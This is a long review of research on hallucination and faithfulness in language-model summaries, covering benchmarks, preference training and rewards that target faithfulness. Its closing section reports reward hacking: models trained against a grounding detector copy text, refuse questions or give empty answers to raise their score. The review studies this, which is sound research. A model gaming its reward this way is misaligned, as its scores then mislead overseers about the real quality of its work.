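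By either figure, InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often as the supervised model. Commentators have taken this as evidence that reinforcement learning made hallucination worse.

That would be surprising, because reinforcement learning might be expected to reduce hallucination. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and an inventor of PPO, argued in a 2023 talk that imitation causes hallucination. A contractor may write an answer using knowledge that the model lacks, and training on that answer teaches the model to state facts it hasn't learned. Reinforcement learning could correct this habit by penalizing wrong answers. But this argument applies to answers from memory. In a closed-domain task, the information the contractor uses is also available to the model in the prompt, so careful demonstrations should teach the model to stay with the source.

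Evidence on answers from memory is mixed. Lin, Gao and colleagues report in *FLAME* that the usual sequence of supervised and preference training often makes a model state more false facts. They study factuality, which can change without any change in faithfulness.

The comparison between the supervised model and InstructGPT doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT did not start from that supervised model. The supervised model trained on the contractors' careful answers 16 times. InstructGPT started from a different model, which had trained on them only twice, with some general text from pretraining mixed in. The researchers then mixed in much more pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Isolating the effect would require comparing InstructGPT with the model it started from, but OpenAI published no hallucination rate for that model.

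Mixing in pretraining text during reinforcement learning clearly mattered on another closed-domain test, SQuAD v2, which asks questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable from it. Answers are scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest supervised model scored 57.7 without examples in its prompt. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 43.7 without pretraining text and 59.9 with it. Wordy answers lower the score even when they are right, so the drop to 43.7 doesn't necessarily mean that the model invented more.

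### Model size, chance and length

The published rates also combine outputs from models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. This doesn't distort comparisons between groups if each size makes up the same share of every group. But the supervised group may contain a larger share of outputs from its 175-billion-parameter model, because the researchers used that model as the baseline for their preference comparisons and may have collected more ratings of it.

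To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the largest model makes things up in 5 percent of outputs and the two smaller ones in 25 percent, regardless of training method. If each size produced a third of the outputs, the combined rate would be 18.3 percent, close to InstructGPT's. If the largest model produced 86 percent of them, the combined rate would be 7.8 percent, the same as the supervised model's. The mix of sizes could explain the whole gap only if size had a very strong effect. The paper's appendix plots the ratings for each size but doesn't list the values.

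Chance is a less likely explanation. Raters classified 11.8 percent of the 3,196 test requests as closed-domain, which would be about 377. The researchers don't report how many outputs they used, but if each rate is based on at least 93 independent outputs, the difference between 7.8 and 17.2 percent is larger than chance would normally produce.

Length is the most plausible alternative explanation. Each output counted as hallucinated if it contained any made-up information, so a longer output had more chances to fail. If every sentence were equally likely to contain an invention, InstructGPT's outputs would have to be only 2.3 times as long as the supervised model's to produce the whole difference (log 0.828 / log 0.922), or 2.9 times as long using the paper's figure of 21 percent.

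The paper doesn't report average output lengths, but several details suggest that the supervised model wrote short responses. The answers it imitated had a median length of 18 tokens for requests that contractors had written and 39 for requests from customers, although these figures cover every kind of task. In the unemployment example, the contractor's two bullet points have 20 words in total and InstructGPT's have 73. When the researchers tested the models for offensive language, they suspected that the supervised model was producing very short or broken responses.

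TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, also provides some evidence. Evaluators judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The results below are for the largest models, with a standard question-and-answer prompt.

| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% |

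Only about half of the supervised model's true answers were informative, compared with nearly all of InstructGPT's. The supervised model avoided many false statements by saying nothing useful. If it did the same with summaries, its low hallucination rate would come with reduced coverage of the source text.

The demonstrations also contained occasional errors, and a model that imitates them learns from those errors. In the unemployment example, the contractor wrote that jobless claims had risen from 860,000, but the figure in the passage is 866,000.

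The full InstructGPT process produced more outputs with invented content than imitation did, but it is unclear from the published figures whether it produced more inventions per sentence, or which part of the process was responsible. Raters still chose InstructGPT over the 175-billion-parameter supervised model about 73 percent of the time across all tasks.

Stiennon and colleagues found the opposite in 2020, when their preference-trained models were more accurate than their supervised ones despite writing longer summaries. The difference may arise because preference training had much more to correct in the 2020 models. Their supervised models had learned from summaries by Reddit users, who often added things that weren't in the post, whereas InstructGPT's supervised model had learned from people paid to answer each request carefully.

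### Instruction tuning and model size

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) also suggests that models can learn much of how to summarize well through careful imitation. People evaluated summaries by ten language models that differed in size and in whether they had gone through instruction tuning, which is training to carry out written requests. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning, not size, was the key to summarizing well without examples in the prompt. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 with 350 million parameters did about as well as the original with 175 billion.

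This doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the gain. OpenAI had trained the instruction-tuned models in that comparison to imitate answers written by people and model outputs that raters had given top marks, not to raise a reward model's score.

The study also found that the reference summaries in the standard news datasets were often poor, which weakened earlier comparisons between models and people. The researchers therefore paid freelance writers for new ones. Evaluators judged the best model summaries to be about as good as the freelancers'. They were rating overall quality, though, on short news articles, and the models have long since been replaced.

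### Rates for more recent assistants

Developers now typically train an assistant to imitate answers written by people and by other models. They then train it on human preferences, other models' judgments, and automatic checks of whether a math answer or a computer program is correct. They rarely publish how much of each they use. A deployed assistant's rate of unsupported statements therefore can't be attributed to human feedback alone.

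Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models on summarization since 2023. By late 2025, the best models scored too similarly on its original 1,000 articles for the ranking to separate them, so the company replaced them with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The new articles cover law, medicine, finance and other fields, and about half are difficult texts such as technical manuals.

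Vectara instructs each model to summarize an article in at most 20 percent of its original length, using only information in the article and making no inferences. Vectara's detector then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals to summarize an article don't count as hallucinations, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized.

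Rates were much higher on the new articles than on the old ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, 3.3 percent. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and most capable model, had a rate of 13.6 percent. With this many articles, the sampling error in either figure is less than a percentage point.

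The detector can be wrong, and the rates again depend on summary length. A summary of the longest articles may run to 6,400 tokens, so even a careful model could fail often. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles and for more difficult ones. But length alone would explain the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite only if Gemini 3 Pro's summaries were more than four times as long. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, so readers can check this for any pair of models.

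The instruction not to infer also makes the test stricter than the definition of faithfulness, which allows safe inferences. If an article says that a shop opened in 1990 and closed in 2000, a summary saying the shop was open for ten years would be faithful but would break Vectara's rule.

Google DeepMind (2024) designed the FACTS Grounding benchmark to test whether a response sticks to a supplied document and has enough detail to satisfy the user. A model therefore can't get a high score by saying very little. The highest score at launch was 83.6 percent, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

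Google DeepMind (2025) later included a revised version of the grounding test in a larger set of tests, which also cover images, facts recalled from memory and web searches. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall average, 68.8 percent, but it scored 69.0 percent on the grounding test, below the 74.2 percent of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the newer model probably does follow supplied documents less reliably.

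The test changed between the score of 83.6 percent and the later scores around 70, so the drop doesn't show that models became worse. A response can also fail by saying too little, so a score of 69 percent doesn't mean that 31 percent of responses contained unsupported statements.

The 2025 figures show that faithfulness was still a problem long after InstructGPT, including for some of the most capable models of the time. Developers have since replaced many of the models tested, so the figures don't give the error rates of the assistants people use in late 2026.

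### Models trained to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as math, rewarding correct final answers. There is no obvious reason this training would teach a model to stay within a source. It might even teach the model to go beyond the source, because solving a problem means deriving things that the problem doesn't state.

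The results on Vectara's revised test fit this concern. Like Gemini 3 Pro, the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the lowest rates, but it is newer than R1 and differs from it in more than reasoning, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

A different judge gave reasoning models much better results. This was FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues' method of giving the judge human annotations of other responses to the same article. On the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), two reasoning models have lower hallucination rates than two well-known models that answer directly:

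| Model | Reasons before answering | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 6.65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | Yes | 9.78% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 16.44% |

The two rankings can both be right. They use different judges, different articles and mostly different models, and FaithJudge also covers answers to questions about an article. Vectara's detector may reject a sound inference because it is worded very differently from the source, while a judge given human annotations may accept it, as people would. If reasoning models make more inferences of this kind, they would do worse with the first judge than with the second. A person would have to read the rejected summaries to find out how many contain real errors.

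Claims that reasoning training increases hallucination often rest on question-answering benchmarks. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made hallucinations considerably more common on such benchmarks. This training may lead a model to guess more often on factual questions without making its summaries less faithful to their source documents.

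Guessing greatly affects error rates in question answering. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with no source text. One, o4-mini, answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and 75 percent incorrectly. The other, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 percent correctly but only 26 percent incorrectly, because it declined to answer the remaining 52 percent. Both models reason, so whether a model reasons can't explain the difference.

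This choice is milder in summarization, because a model can leave out a doubtful statement and still produce a useful summary, only with less coverage. Training that rewards complete answers could therefore increase unsupported content in both question answering and summarization, but the rate on questions like those in SimpleQA can't predict the rate in summaries.

A convincing test would compare one model's summaries before and after it is trained for reasoning. The summaries would need to be similar in length, and people would have to check them against the source. The public rankings instead compare finished products that differ in size, age and training data.

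### Summaries that claim more than the study

A summary can make an unsupported claim without inventing a name, date or event, by making a scientific result sound broader than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied this problem in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. Suppose a paper reports that a drug reduced pain in the patients of one trial. A summary that says "the drug reduces pain" may take every word from the paper and still be unsupported. It drops the limit to those patients and turns a past observation into a general rule.

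The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared 4,900 summaries with the original scientific texts and recorded whether each summary generalized more broadly than its source. Most models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases.

They also found that the odds of a summary containing a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models as for people (95 percent confidence interval, 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than this ratio of odds suggests. If 20 percent of human summaries contained a broad generalization, for example, about 55 percent of the models' summaries would, or 2.7 times as many.

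Some of these generalizations are more serious than others. Readers may disagree about whether changing "reduced" to "reduces" makes a medical claim or only alters the style, and scientists often describe their own results in the present tense, so a strict count includes some wording that a rater would accept. But a doctor who reads that a treatment works, without learning that the trial included only young adults, could make a bad decision.

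One would expect models to overgeneralize if they are trained on the choices of raters who notice obvious inventions but overlook plausible overstatements. A broad claim is also shorter and sounds more confident than a fully qualified one, and people tend to miss errors in confident text. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the models could have learned to overgeneralize from press releases and news reports during pretraining. Newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones, even as models improved in other ways.

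## Training on feedback aimed at faithfulness

A choice between two whole summaries gives little information about their accuracy. If that is why preference-trained models still add unsupported statements, training on a signal that measures faithfulness should remove more of them. A clean test would be to train two copies of one model on the same texts, one on overall preferences and the other on faithfulness, and have people count the errors in both copies' summaries. No published summarization study discussed here does all of this. Most compare faithfulness training with imitation or with no further training, which can show that the signal works but not that it works better than overall preferences.

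### An entailment model as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, kept the outline of the 2020 method but replaced the reward model. They first trained T5, in its 11-billion-parameter version, to imitate the reference summaries in XSum. This supervised model then wrote summaries of articles, and an entailment model of the same size estimated the probability that the article supports each summary. The logarithm of that probability was the reward. The model received it once, at the end of the summary, with no indication of which words were at fault. A KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. For an article x and a summary y, the quantity to maximize was

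R(x, y) = (1 − α) log P(supported | x, y) − α log[π(y|x) / π_SL(y|x)],

where π is the model in training, π_SL is the supervised model, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a change to a summary raises the probability of support from 50 to 90 percent, which raises its logarithm by 0.59. With α at 0.1, the change pays as long as it adds less than 5.3 to the log ratio, a factor of about 200 in probability. With α at 0.2, the limit is 2.4, or a factor of about 10.

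The researchers trained a version with each value. For 100 articles, three raters then judged each summary, answering "no" if they saw even a slight fault. The table gives percentages, except for length.

| Summaries | Passed by entailment model | Supported, according to raters | Covers the important content | Concise | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
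| Supervised, on references the entailment model passed | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 |
| BBC journalists (reference) | – | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 | – |

With the weaker penalty, the share of supported summaries doubled, a gain of 29 points. The paper gives margins of error of about 5 points. The real margins are wider, because three ratings of the same summary were treated as independent, but still too small to explain the gain. Using the same entailment model to remove unsupported reference summaries from the training data achieved very little, so the gain depended on reinforcement learning as well as on the entailment model's signal. The two reinforcement learning versions also differed in how randomly they chose words, so the penalty may not account for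 the whole difference between them.

The summaries became 18 percent shorter. To see what they had lost, Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment model's classification changed during training with the stronger penalty. In 27 of them, the model dropped a detail, such as a place or a time. In 13, it used a broader description, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" rather than "landed in Florida". In 16, it changed the main claim. Copying rose only a little. The share of words that also occur in the article went from 69 to 75 percent, but copied stretches still averaged about one word.

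Despite the missing details, raters were more likely to say that the shorter summaries covered the important content, perhaps because an XSum summary is a single sentence and an invented detail takes up space in it. Omissions would do more harm in a longer summary.

### The errors that the entailment model passed

The entailment model passed 94.7 percent of the best version's summaries, but raters accepted only 56.6 percent. So at least 38 percent passed even though raters judged them unsupported, compared with at least 37 percent for the supervised model. These estimates are approximate because the entailment figures cover the whole test set and the ratings cover only 100 articles. Training seems to have removed the errors that the entailment model could detect and left the rest about as common as before.

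A majority of raters found 39 of the best version's 100 summaries unsupported. In 28 of those, the error was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article doesn't give his job. The entailment model had passed most of these. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on world knowledge. If so, it was checking whether the addition was true, not whether the article supported it. Human raters also tend to overlook plausible additions like these, so replacing them with the entailment model left part of the original problem unsolved.

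The researchers also applied their method to TL;DR and compared the results with the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had published. The entailment model passed 99.4 percent of the researchers' summaries and 94.6 percent of those by the model trained on human preferences. This comparison is not a clean test of the hypothesis, because the two projects started from different models, the human-preference summaries were 40 percent longer, and the researchers' model had been trained to score well on the entailment model. A question-answering metric not used in training gave a smaller gap, 77.6 against 74.2, and no people rated these summaries.

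### A different rater with the same question

The problem may lie with the raters rather than the question they answer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained two summarizers on TL;DR from the same starting model. The first used a reward model trained on the human choices in the 2020 dataset, and the second used one trained on the choices of PaLM 2, a large language model. The prompt asked PaLM 2 to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, so it was still judging summaries as wholes. PaLM 2 agreed with 78 percent of the choices that human raters had made with high confidence.

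People preferred the summarizer trained on human labels to the supervised model 73 percent of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 71 percent of the time. When they compared the two directly, they chose each half the time.

When they read the summaries, Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details when the model trained on AI labels did not. In one case it gave the poster's age as 20, which the post neither states nor implies. But the model trained on AI labels tended to end summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. This addition is also unsupported, and it closely resembles the "What should I do?" that the smaller reward model of 2020 favored.

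The researchers followed up with a blind ranking of 70 pairs for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and found no significant difference. A test this small could easily miss a real difference, since one model would have to win about 63 percent of the comparisons for the result to be statistically significant. The experiment does suggest that a more patient rater makes no dramatic difference when accuracy is only one of several criteria.

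### Pairs of summaries on which two metrics agree

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, came closer to a direct test. They built preference pairs without human labels. A model wrote two summaries of the same text, for example its most probable and second most probable, which usually differ by only a few words. Two programs then scored both summaries: SummaC, which uses entailment, and another that measures how similar the summary's sentences are in meaning to those of the source. The researchers kept a pair only if both programs scored the same summary higher, which removed between 27 and 37 percent of pairs.

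The two summaries in such a pair have nearly identical wording and differ mainly in the changed detail, so a model trained on the pair can't learn a preference for length or style from it.

Training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. For a preferred summary y₁ and a rejected summary y₂, it minimizes

−log σ(β log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]),

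where π_ref is the starting model. This is the pairwise loss of an ordinary reward model, except that the score of a summary is now how much more probable it has become since training began. Lowering the loss makes the model more likely to write the preferred summary relative to the rejected one.

For TL;DR, Ye and colleagues also report results for models trained on the human choices collected in 2020. The middle columns give AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source text supports a summary, which they did not use in training. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons in which ChatGPT, judging overall quality, preferred the metric-trained model's summary to that of the model trained on human choices.

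| Model | Before preference training | Human choices | Agreeing metrics | Overall wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4B) | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 39.2 |

Support fell for all three models when they were trained on overall preferences and rose when they were trained on the metrics, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also predicts the result in the last column, where optimizing for one quality made the summaries worse on the others. ChatGPT's explanations suggest that it favored the other summaries for their extra detail, while the metric-trained models left out details they might have got wrong.

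However, the models in this comparison differ in more than their feedback signal. Those trained on human choices used a reward model and PPO, with comparisons of other models' summaries, while the metric-trained ones used DPO on pairs of their own summaries. Another group had trained the GPT-J version. A second automatic metric, FactCC, agreed with AlignScore on BART and Llama but showed a small gain for GPT-J from human choices (30.9 to 34.1). The drop on AlignScore is also hard to reconcile with the judgments of the 2020 raters, who found preference-trained summaries more accurate than supervised ones. Without human counts of errors in these summaries, it is unclear how much the metrics overstate the loss.

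The paper credits part of its success to the agreement filter. For BART on XSum, the filter raised AlignScore from 78.5 to 86.6, but across all 16 combinations of model, dataset and type of pair, it raised the score in 11 and lowered it in 5. Requiring the two programs to agree can't correct a mistake they both make, and averaging several reward models has the same limitation.

### Clinical summaries

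In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had models turn a doctor's account of a hospital stay into a plain-language summary for the patient, and had people count the errors. The model writes a draft, a detector marks suspect passages, and the model revises them, repeating this until the detector finds nothing or a limit is reached. DPO then trains the model on pairs of drafts and revisions, with the revision preferred. After training, the model writes each summary in one pass, without the detector.

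Clinicians who did not know which model had written a summary marked the errors. Two worked on each summary and settled their disagreements. The counts for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Unsupported details | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Imitating clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revising drafts without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revising drafts with the detector MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
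| Preference training on MedCat revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Imitating experts nearly doubled the errors, and all of the increase was in unsupported details. This is probably because clinicians draw on more than the account being summarized when they write to a patient, as the annotation guidelines note. Like the references in XSum and TL;DR, their summaries therefore include details that the source doesn't support, even if those details are correct.

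Preference training cut unsupported details by two thirds but did not reduce contradictions. MedCat links medical terms in the summary to terms in the record, so it is well suited to finding a drug that is not in the record. It would probably miss a sentence that uses the right terms but gets their relationship wrong. Revision removed most contradictions even without a detector, but the model trained on revised summaries did not learn to avoid them.

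The error counts are small, and if errors occurred independently, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 29 against 15 about one time in twenty. The researchers also report the result from the detector that worked best, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. In a check by a single clinician, errors fell from 26 to 13 for a smaller Llama model but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B. Clinicians rated the preference-trained Llama 3.1 summaries as more relevant than those from prompting alone (3.90 against 3.23), so the model probably did not become more accurate just by leaving out important information. Seethakantha and colleagues did not train a model on overall preferences, so the study does not show whether training on clinicians' ordinary choices would have worked as well.

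### Planted errors and small models

A simpler way to get preference pairs is to add errors to good summaries. *TrueBrief* used reference summaries as the preferred answers and created the rejected ones by replacing names and other details with false ones and rewriting some sentences to include ungrounded material. It trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes with DPO and used GPT-4o to estimate the share of supported statements.

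| Parameters | Untrained | Imitation | DPO on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The advantage over imitation disappears at 3 billion parameters. The larger models had little room to improve on this measure. They may also have stopped making the crude errors that the researchers planted in the rejected summaries, in which case they would learn little from being trained to avoid them.

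Damaging the summaries more didn't make them better training data. For the smallest model, adding false details with light rewriting gave a score of 0.77, but with heavy rewriting the score was only 0.71, lower than imitation. According to the researchers, a heavily rewritten summary also differs in style, and the model learns the style. Ye and colleagues likewise got better results from pairs with similar wording.

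### Marking the error

Ziegler and colleagues suggested in 2019 that raters describe or correct what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing between summaries. The *DeFacto* dataset, used in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), contains this kind of feedback for XSum. Annotators found factual errors in one model's summaries, explained them and wrote corrections. The researchers showed that models can use this feedback to produce more factually consistent summaries. They also describe the annotation as complicated and slow, which kept the dataset small.

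The best comparison between marked errors and preferences between whole answers comes from question answering. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had a model answer questions in several sentences using supplied passages, a closed-domain task like summarization. Workers marked three kinds of fault: irrelevant or repetitive text, facts that were wrong or could not be verified from the passages, and missing information. The same group of workers also gave ordinary preferences between pairs drawn from four answers. Each task took about six minutes per question, and the workers agreed with each other more about the faults than about the preferences.

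The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. The factual-error model scored each sentence as the summarizer finished it, so a false sentence lowered the reward for that sentence but not for earlier ones. The total reward was a weighted sum of the three scores minus a KL penalty. The researchers could therefore set the penalty for unsupported details directly by changing a weight, whereas with overall preferences that penalty depends on the trade-offs raters happened to make.

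Training on marked faults did better than training on overall choices for every kind of fault, in both human and automatic evaluation. Both methods started from the same supervised model and used PPO. This is the strongest support for the hypothesis, but the method both asked about facts and located the errors, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. The answers were also short, averaging about 65 words. Highlighted errors had not helped in the 2021 books project, perhaps because they were used only to prepare an ordinary reward model, whereas Wu, Hu and colleagues rewarded each sentence.

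Language models can mark errors far more cheaply than people can. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark unfaithful passages in summaries by four smaller models, which gave them 111,897 training examples. They then compared ways to make the marked words less probable. The most obvious, gradient ascent, reverses the usual loss and so rewards the model for lowering log p, where p is the probability of a marked word. Log p has no lower limit, so cutting p from 1 percent to 0.01 percent earns as much reward as cutting it from 100 percent to 1 percent. When gradient ascent was given much weight, the models could no longer write coherent text. Unlikelihood training instead minimizes −log(1 − p), which is 2.3 when p is 90 percent but only 0.01 when p is 1 percent, so the model gains little from making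 an already improbable word even less probable.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.75 out of 5 on dialogue summaries after unlikelihood training, compared with 4.58 after training on faithful summaries alone. The gain is small, and GPT-4o both marked the training errors and gave the scores, so errors it tends to miss would be left out of both. AlignScore also rose, from 0.900 to 0.918, but BARTScore got slightly worse. Huang and colleagues left a comparison with DPO to future work.

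*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) also compares AI labels that give a single score from 1 to 5 with labels that give separate percentages for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, based on individual sentences and key facts. The paper uses the percentages as its finest level of feedback because they agree better with human judgments.

### Faithfulness as one part of a larger reward

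Developers who want useful summaries will rarely reward faithfulness alone. In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 to summarize chat conversations, using a reward for length and similarity to a reference summary. They then added a language model's score based on written criteria: 40 percent for covering key information, 30 for understanding what speakers imply, 20 for faithfulness and 10 for conciseness. The share of claims that a separate detector classified as supported rose from 69 to 84 percent when the model reasoned before answering, and from 67 to 80 percent when it didn't.

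Faithfulness made up only a fifth of the added score, so an explicit criterion may not need much weight to have an effect. But the criterion for implied meaning also penalized fabrication, and the original reward contained no judgment of quality. The experiment therefore shows an improvement over rewarding similarity to a reference, but it provides little evidence about overall human preferences, and no people checked the results.

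*MedAgent-R1* (2026) shows how a combined score can hide a loss of factual support. Training a medical model only on whether its final answers were right raised correctness by 0.60 points and consistency by 0.78, but lowered factual support by 0.43. The average of all five qualities measured still rose, from 3.42 to 3.65. Adding a reward for faithfulness raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 without meaningfully affecting correctness. The task was medical reasoning from evidence, not summarization, but the result is relevant to the concern that training for correct answers can make a model less faithful to its sources.

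### Learning to satisfy the detector

A model trained against a detector can overoptimize its score by writing statements that are supported but useless, or unsupported statements that the detector misses. There is much better evidence for the first. Roit and colleagues found that their smallest model, with 220 million parameters, raised its entailment score by writing summaries half as long as the references. The larger models barely changed the length of their summaries in the same experiment.

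Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied the problem directly, again with questions about supplied passages. Their reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a detector finds supported. If a share ρ of the sentences is copied, and the detector supports copied sentences at the rate s_c and the model's own sentences at the rate s_a, then

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

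In one set of human-labeled answers, 1.9 percent of copied sentences and 12.2 percent of other sentences were unsupported. At these rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from 20 to 80 percent raises R from 0.90 to 0.96, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Qwen3.5-9B learned to do this and more when the researchers trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also tried the usual defenses. An "empty" sentence is one that the detector accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All figures except length are percentages.

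| Training | Sentences supported | Correct answers included | Text copied | Refusals | Empty sentences | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 73.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 13.7 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 60.0 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 36.9 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 55.7 |

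Without a defense, the model reached almost perfect support by writing 14-word answers made up mostly of copied words. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. The penalty on copying led the model to decline most questions. Every method raised the detector's score and lowered the share of correct answers.

Copying is less of a fault in a summary than in an answer to a question, and readers may welcome it. The danger for summaries is that they leave out too much of the article. A summarizer that always copied an article's first sentence would receive the highest possible score under this reward.

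There is less evidence that training teaches models to make unsupported statements that a detector misses. In the XSum experiment, undetected errors stayed about as common as before, which suggests that the model kept making old errors and did not learn new ones. Longer training or a weaker detector might give a different result. Ramprasad and Wallace found that adding an empty phrase to a summary raises its score with some detectors, and reinforcement learning often exploits such weaknesses. One response is to keep improving the detector. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a generator and a detector against each other, and tracks how many of the generator's supposed hallucinations are real, because the generator can also exploit flaws in its reward.

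Pham and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their version rewards a sentence only if the passages support it, the model did not copy it, and it adds information that was not in the question. It also compares individual sentences rather than whole answers, so an empty sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the trained models typically made 38 percent fewer errors in their own sentences, as estimated by a language model not used in training, and wrote 46 percent more supported sentences. Two other language models compared whole answers and rated the trained models' answers about equal to those of the untrained models and better than those from any other training method in the study.
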